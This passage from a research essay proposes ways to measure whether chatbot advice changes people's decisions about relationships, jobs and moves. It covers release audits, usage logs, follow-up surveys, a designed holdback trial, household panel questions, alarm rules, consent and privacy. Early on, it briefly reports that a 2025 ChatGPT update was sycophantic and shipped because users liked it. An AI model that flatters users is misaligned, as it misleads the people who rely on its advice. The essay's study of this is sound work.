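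| Questions in household panels | Universities and statistical agencies | Yearly interviews, plus official records | A few minutes per interview | One to two years | Few people ask about any one decision |
| Paying people to give up AI | Universities | Surveys | $40,000 for 625 people | Weeks | Too short for most life decisions |

### Testing and publishing each change of model

AI companies already assign users to different versions of a model at random. Before a release, OpenAI tries the new version on a small number of users and compares their ratings and usage with those of other users, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The April 2025 update did well on these measures. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users seemed to like it. OpenAI could have measured effects on life decisions, which ratings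 can't measure, by asking the same users six months later whether they had left a job or a partner.

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy at the time. It has since promised to add one, and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch. A company could cheaply add a test of lean by asking every new version the same questions about life decisions. It would need to collect human answers only once. At $20 an hour, the rate *Tailored to you* paid participants, three answers to each of 1,000 questions would cost $15,000 if each answer took 15 minutes. An outside group should keep some of the questions secret from the company, so that it can't train its models to pass the test.

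Outside researchers also need to know when the advice changed. OpenAI promised in 2025 to announce even subtle updates. But when it announced in August of that year that ChatGPT shouldn't tell people whether to break up, it said only that the change was "rolling out soon". A useful log would show the share of users on each version each day, along with the audit results. The company would also keep old versions available for outside audits.

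Companies could also publish how many people in each region ask about each decision every month. Anthropic (2026) already releases monthly usage data in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Sorting 10 million conversations a month would cost about $4,900 at the 2024 price Anthropic reported for its classification system. Companies should count people rather than conversations and, to protect privacy, leave out regions with too few users. When a company changes its classifier, it should run the old and new ones side by side for a few months so that a change in the sorting isn't mistaken for a change in what people ask.

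### Letting outsiders study the records

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups run their own studies of Claude conversations: a Stanford laboratory, an Oxford laboratory and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each analysed about 250,000 conversations through Anthropic's classification system and saw only categories and percentages. Under the contracts, Anthropic could review the results for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and anything that could help people misuse Claude, but it could not block findings because they were inconvenient.

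Anthropic still decided which data to share. According to its appendix on the pilot, it altered or removed categories covering between 3% and 4.3% of the conversations in each study. Each set of results also needed a privacy review, which slowed the pilot and kept the researchers from refining their questions by trial and error. They tested the questions on a public collection of chats instead, but some that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude data.

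A study of divorce would need far more conversations. At the rates in Anthropic's guidance study, 250,000 conversations would include about 1,800 on relationships and perhaps only 90 from people deciding whether to leave a spouse. The researchers also couldn't find out what happened to users afterwards, because that requires contacting them.

### Following up people who asked for advice

In April 2026, Anthropic described following up with people who had received guidance from Claude as a promising approach, but it doesn't appear to have published any results. The follow-up would use Anthropic Interviewer, a tool in which Claude interviews people and adapts its questions to their answers. This suits open questions about why people made a decision, but questions about what they did should have fixed wording so that everyone answers the same ones.

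Since April, Anthropic (2026) has invited a small random group of Claude users each month to answer questions about AI and their work. It invites different people each month, so the survey can show changes in the average answer but doesn't follow anyone over time. The interview terms allow Anthropic to compare a person's answers across studies and combine them with aggregated usage summaries. Participants in a study of life decisions would have to agree to more, because researchers would need to know when each person asked for advice, which version answered and which way the person was already leaning.

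OpenAI has already linked individual records in this way. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint project with the MIT Media Lab, combined three kinds of evidence:

1. AI classifiers looked for emotional content in more than 3 million conversations, without anyone reading them.
2. Users answered 4,076 short surveys about ChatGPT, which the researchers linked to their accounts.
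3. In a separate trial, people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly varied whether they typed or spoke to it, and whether they discussed personal matters.

Samples that link survey answers to conversations shrink quickly. After excluding people who chatted mostly in other languages, the researchers could compare the two for only about 400 users. The trial paid $100 to each person who finished, but only 981 of its 2,539 recruits did.

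In the original results, people who used ChatGPT more were lonelier at the end of the trial. The researchers hadn't assigned anyone to use it more, so lonely people may have chatted longer. An updated report found no significant effects of the conditions the researchers did assign, according to *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026). Follow-up surveys of people who asked for advice have the same limitation. If 40% of people who ask about leaving a partner have left six months later, nobody can tell from that figure how many would have left anyway.

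The surveys would still provide numbers other studies need, such as that 40%. A survey after one month would find people who resigned or moved out quickly, one after six months would show whether they had gone back, and one after a year would cover slower decisions and regrets. Researchers could also repeat a question from the 28-day OpenAI and MIT trial, which asked people before and after the trial whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) uses the answers to study whether talking to a chatbot changes that choice.

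Invitations should go out by email, because in-app invitations won't reach people who have stopped using the app. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a study of Character.AI users, 108 of the 439 people who completed the second survey no longer used any chatbot.

### A holdback study of relationship advice

In a holdback, a randomly chosen group of users keeps the old version of a product while others get the new one. Suppose a company plans to change the instructions its chatbot follows when somebody asks whether to leave a partner. In an audit, the old version recommends leaving in 35% of cases and the new one in 23%, and both otherwise suggest trying to repair the relationship. If a chatbot's recommendation had the same effect on break-ups as Levitt's coin (16.7 percentage points), the new version would lower the break-up rate among users who ask by 0.12 × 16.7, or about 2 percentage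 points.

The company and a university register this prediction, get approval from an ethics board and begin with a pilot. *Tailored to you* describes a pilot with 119 people. The researchers read the conversations, found that the model sometimes made them more emotional, and changed the instructions before starting the main study.

**Consent.** The company asks adult users whether it may vary how the chatbot advises them on personal decisions, including relationships, and survey them over the next year. It tells them they won't know which version they have. It asks everyone in advance, because someone who has just asked about their marriage may be too upset to consider a consent form carefully. Users can leave at any time and have their data deleted. Those who decline get the new version when the company releases it.

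**Eligibility.** A participant enters the study when they first ask the chatbot whether to leave a partner, provided they consented at least a week earlier. The study excludes anyone whose message mentions violence, threats, fear of the partner or thoughts of suicide, and they get the chatbot's normal safety response. When a participant mentions violence only later, both versions of the chatbot give the same safety advice, and the researchers keep that person in the analysis. One version might lead more people to mention violence, in which case dropping them would make the two groups different.

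Software randomly assigns each eligible participant to either the current or the new instructions, which apply to all their relationship questions over the next six months. The model is otherwise identical, so any difference in outcomes comes from the instructions.

**Outcomes.** The main outcome is whether the relationship has ended after six months. If 40% would end under the current version, detecting a fall to 38% takes about 9,600 answers per group, or about 14,000 people per group if 70% respond. Three surveys at $10 each, the follow-up payment in *Living with AI Companions*, would cost at most $840,000. If 5% of participants ask about leaving a partner during the year, filling both groups would require consent from about 560,000 people in relationships, so only a company with a very large number of users could run the study.

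Divorce is a secondary outcome, taken from court records for married participants who consent to the use of their records. If half of the participants are married and 6% of those would divorce within a year, the study could detect only a change of about 1.1 percentage points or more.

**Stopping rule.** An independent committee reviews the results once half of the six-month answers are in, and ends the study if the two groups' break-up rates differ by more than about 3.3 percentage points. A gap that large would arise by chance in about one in 1,000 studies, so one early look hardly affects the overall risk of a false alarm. For reports of violence or self-harm, the committee reviews the data every month and acts on much weaker evidence, because continuing a dangerous study does more damage than stopping a safe one.

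**Analysis.** The researchers compare everybody assigned to one version with everybody assigned to the other, including people who ignored the advice or took their questions to a different chatbot. They also compare the two groups' response rates. If 65% of the people who had separated in one group answered, against 70% of everybody else, a true break-up rate of 40% in that group would appear as 38.2%. That error is nearly as large as the predicted effect. As a negative control, the surveys ask whether participants have been laid off, which relationship advice shouldn't change. A gap in layoffs would suggest that different kinds of people had answered in the two groups.

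Participants' partners haven't agreed to take part, and the study could endanger some of them or the participants. A violent husband might see a notification reading "Tell us about your separation". Invitations should therefore refer only to a study of life changes, and participants should choose how the researchers contact them. The researchers shouldn't contact partners or ask for their names. Divorce records name both spouses, so the office that matches the records should tell the researchers only whether and when the participant divorced. The ethics board should include somebody who works with victims of domestic violence.

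### What researchers can do without a company

Household panels such as Germany's Socio-Economic Panel and Britain's Understanding Society interview the same people year after year, and already record separations, job changes and moves. They could add these questions:

1. In the past 12 months, have you seriously considered ending your relationship, leaving your job, moving to another area, starting a degree, or starting or stopping a medical treatment?
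2. (For each one considered) In which month did you first consider it?
3. Whom or what did you ask what you should do? Tick all that apply: partner, friend or relative, professional, online forum, search engine, AI chatbot, somebody else, nobody.
4. (If AI chatbot) In which month did you first ask it? Had you already decided by then?
5. Did it mostly suggest going ahead, mostly suggest not going ahead, or neither?
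6. If you hadn't been able to use a chatbot, whom or what would you have asked?
7. (For everyone) How likely are you, from 0 to 100, to separate, leave your job or move in the next 12 months?

The last question matters most, because the panel will have a record of what people intended before they asked an AI. The list leaves out "Did AI change your decision?" because people can't answer it reliably. Respondents should enter their answers on a screen themselves, since their partner may be in the room.

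A panel of 10,000 couples could measure the share who asked an AI for advice to within about half a percentage point, but too few of those couples would divorce for researchers to detect a 10% increase in their divorce rate. Pooling panels from several countries would help, as would asking respondents for permission to link their answers to their divorce, employment and address records for the next ten years. Researchers should check whether people who refuse had reported unhappier relationships than those who agree.

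Researchers could also pay people to stop using AI, which requires no cooperation from AI companies. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services, so participants couldn't switch from ChatGPT to Claude on their computers. It also detected ChatGPT messages sent from phones, but not the use of other chatbots on phones.

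The 14-day group became slightly less lonely than the other group, by about 0.1 standard deviations, and interacted with more people in person. When the researchers asked the 14-day group how their social lives had changed, in 7.7% of answers people mentioned turning to others for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. This is some of the most direct evidence of what people do without AI, but probably few of them were facing a major decision.

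About 81% of those in the 14-day group who finished the study complied fully. Dropout was higher in the one-day group, where 74% finished, compared with 86% of the 14-day group. This may be because people giving up AI for longer could earn an $80 bonus. The payments came to at most about $40,000. Extending the ban to six months at the same $40 a week would cost $1,040 per person, or about $10 million for a group of 9,600. Even a six-month break from AI would not reproduce a world in which chatbots never arrived.

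Teams should register their predictions for all these studies before the data arrive, including the direction, rough size and timing of the effect. Zhao and colleagues registered a plan and listed their departures from it, so readers can see that they changed their main statistical model.

### When to raise an alarm

With many decisions, regions and months to check, a monitoring programme will produce false alarms unless it sets rules in advance. It could announce a probable shift only when three conditions hold:

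1. The change is in the direction that the audit predicted.
2. At least two independent sources show it.
3. A negative control stays flat.

With 20 tests and no real effects, counting only results in the predicted direction still leaves a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. If a second independent source must show the same result, that chance drops to about 1.2%, but the programme will miss more real shifts. If each source has an 80% chance of detecting a shift, both will detect it only 64% of the time.

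A holdback and a household panel would count as independent sources because they don't share the same errors. A recession can also move several sources at once, so the programme needs the negative control. The control must be precise enough to rule out a similar rise. If resignations rise by 5% and layoffs appear unchanged, but with a margin of error of 10%, layoffs may have risen just as much.

The rise in lawsuits without lawyers would not have met these conditions. Nobody appears to have registered a prediction, the two main studies use the same federal records, and the complex cases are a doubtful control. AI probably caused part of that rise, so a programme that required all the conditions would have missed a real effect, at least for a while. The programme could add a lower level of alert for changes that meet only one or two conditions. Researchers would then collect more data, such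 as state court records, without announcing that AI was the cause.

### Consent and privacy

The closest precedent for randomising a product and tracking life decisions is a LinkedIn experiment that varied the new contacts suggested to 20 million users over five years and measured who later changed jobs. The Hastings Center's *Clicking ‘Accept’ Is Not Informed Consent* points out that none of them knew about the experiment. Some kinds of contact led to more job moves than others, so some users must have had better chances of finding a job. This conflicts with the defence given by Karthik Rajkumar of LinkedIn, who said in a story carried by NZ Herald that "No one was put at a disadvantage to find a job."

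Advice on marriage or health is more sensitive than a list of suggested contacts. Phang and colleagues write that users should be told about experiments on emotional well-being and should opt in, which is a reasonable minimum for experiments on marriage and health advice too. Companies should also compare only versions they would be willing to release to everyone, and should never knowingly assign anyone worse medical advice.

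Companies already change the advice that millions of people get, without asking them or finding out what happens next. Randomly assigning volunteers to one of two acceptable versions is probably safer than giving everybody an untested one, though some people will object to randomising such advice even with consent. A drawback of relying on volunteers is that they may trust AI more than other people do and follow its advice more readily. Researchers can use household panels to measure how much the two groups differ.

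Privacy is harder to protect in a study that follows individuals than in one that counts conversations. A record that somebody asked about divorce could hurt them in a custody dispute. Phang and colleagues had classifiers attach categories to conversations and didn't store the text for their study. Researchers could do the same, keep names in a separate office, and delete the key that links names to categories when the follow-up ends. A court might still demand the records while the study is running, so the consent form should mention that risk.

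### Companies' interest in the result

A company that finds its chatbot is breaking up marriages has a strong reason not to publish the finding. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports that American school districts have accused Meta of withholding unfavourable findings in 2020. In a study called Project Mercury, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and the districts allege that Meta then ended the research. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, replied that the study was a pilot to test whether researchers could overcome "expectation effects", and that it had failed, as LegalReader reports. Such effects could lead people to report feeling better without Facebook because they expected to.

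That explanation could be correct, but outsiders couldn't judge it if only the company knew about the study. Registering studies publicly before they begin would at least show when a company stopped one early. Outside researchers should also hold a copy of the data, and the independent committee, not the company, should decide when to stop. Anthropic's pilot gave researchers the right to publish, but Anthropic chose the three groups and hasn't committed to expanding the programme. Companies could also refuse to take part, which is a good reason to fund household panels, whose data don't depend on companies' cooperation.

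### People who use several chatbots

A company running a holdback can't control what its users ask elsewhere. If 30% of participants took their relationship questions to another chatbot, the measured effect would shrink to about 70% of its size, and the study would need about twice as many people. Surveys can show how common this is, but removing those people would bias the analysis, since they may have switched because they disliked one version's advice. If companies used the same categories for their regional counts, they could compare them and at least see whether advice-seeking was growing overall or moving between products.

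### Deciding which shifts are harmful

More break-ups could mean that chatbots are destroying good relationships or that they are helping people leave bad ones. Researchers should therefore say in advance which changes would count as harmful and which as beneficial, as *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* recommends.

The surveys could measure well-being, safety, income and how any children are doing. The fair comparison is between everybody assigned to each version, whether they separated or not. If one version leads more people to separate, the people who separate under it may have had better or worse relationships to begin with than those who separate under the other. A comparison of how many regret separating would then no longer be between randomly assigned groups.

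Even good measurements won't always settle whether a change was harmful. If a new version led to more divorces, and a year later the people who had asked for advice were happier but their former partners were less happy, the answer would depend on how much weight the partners' unhappiness deserves. The holdback wouldn't reveal that conflict, because it doesn't survey partners, in order to protect them. Household panels could, since many interview both members of a couple and keep following them after they separate.
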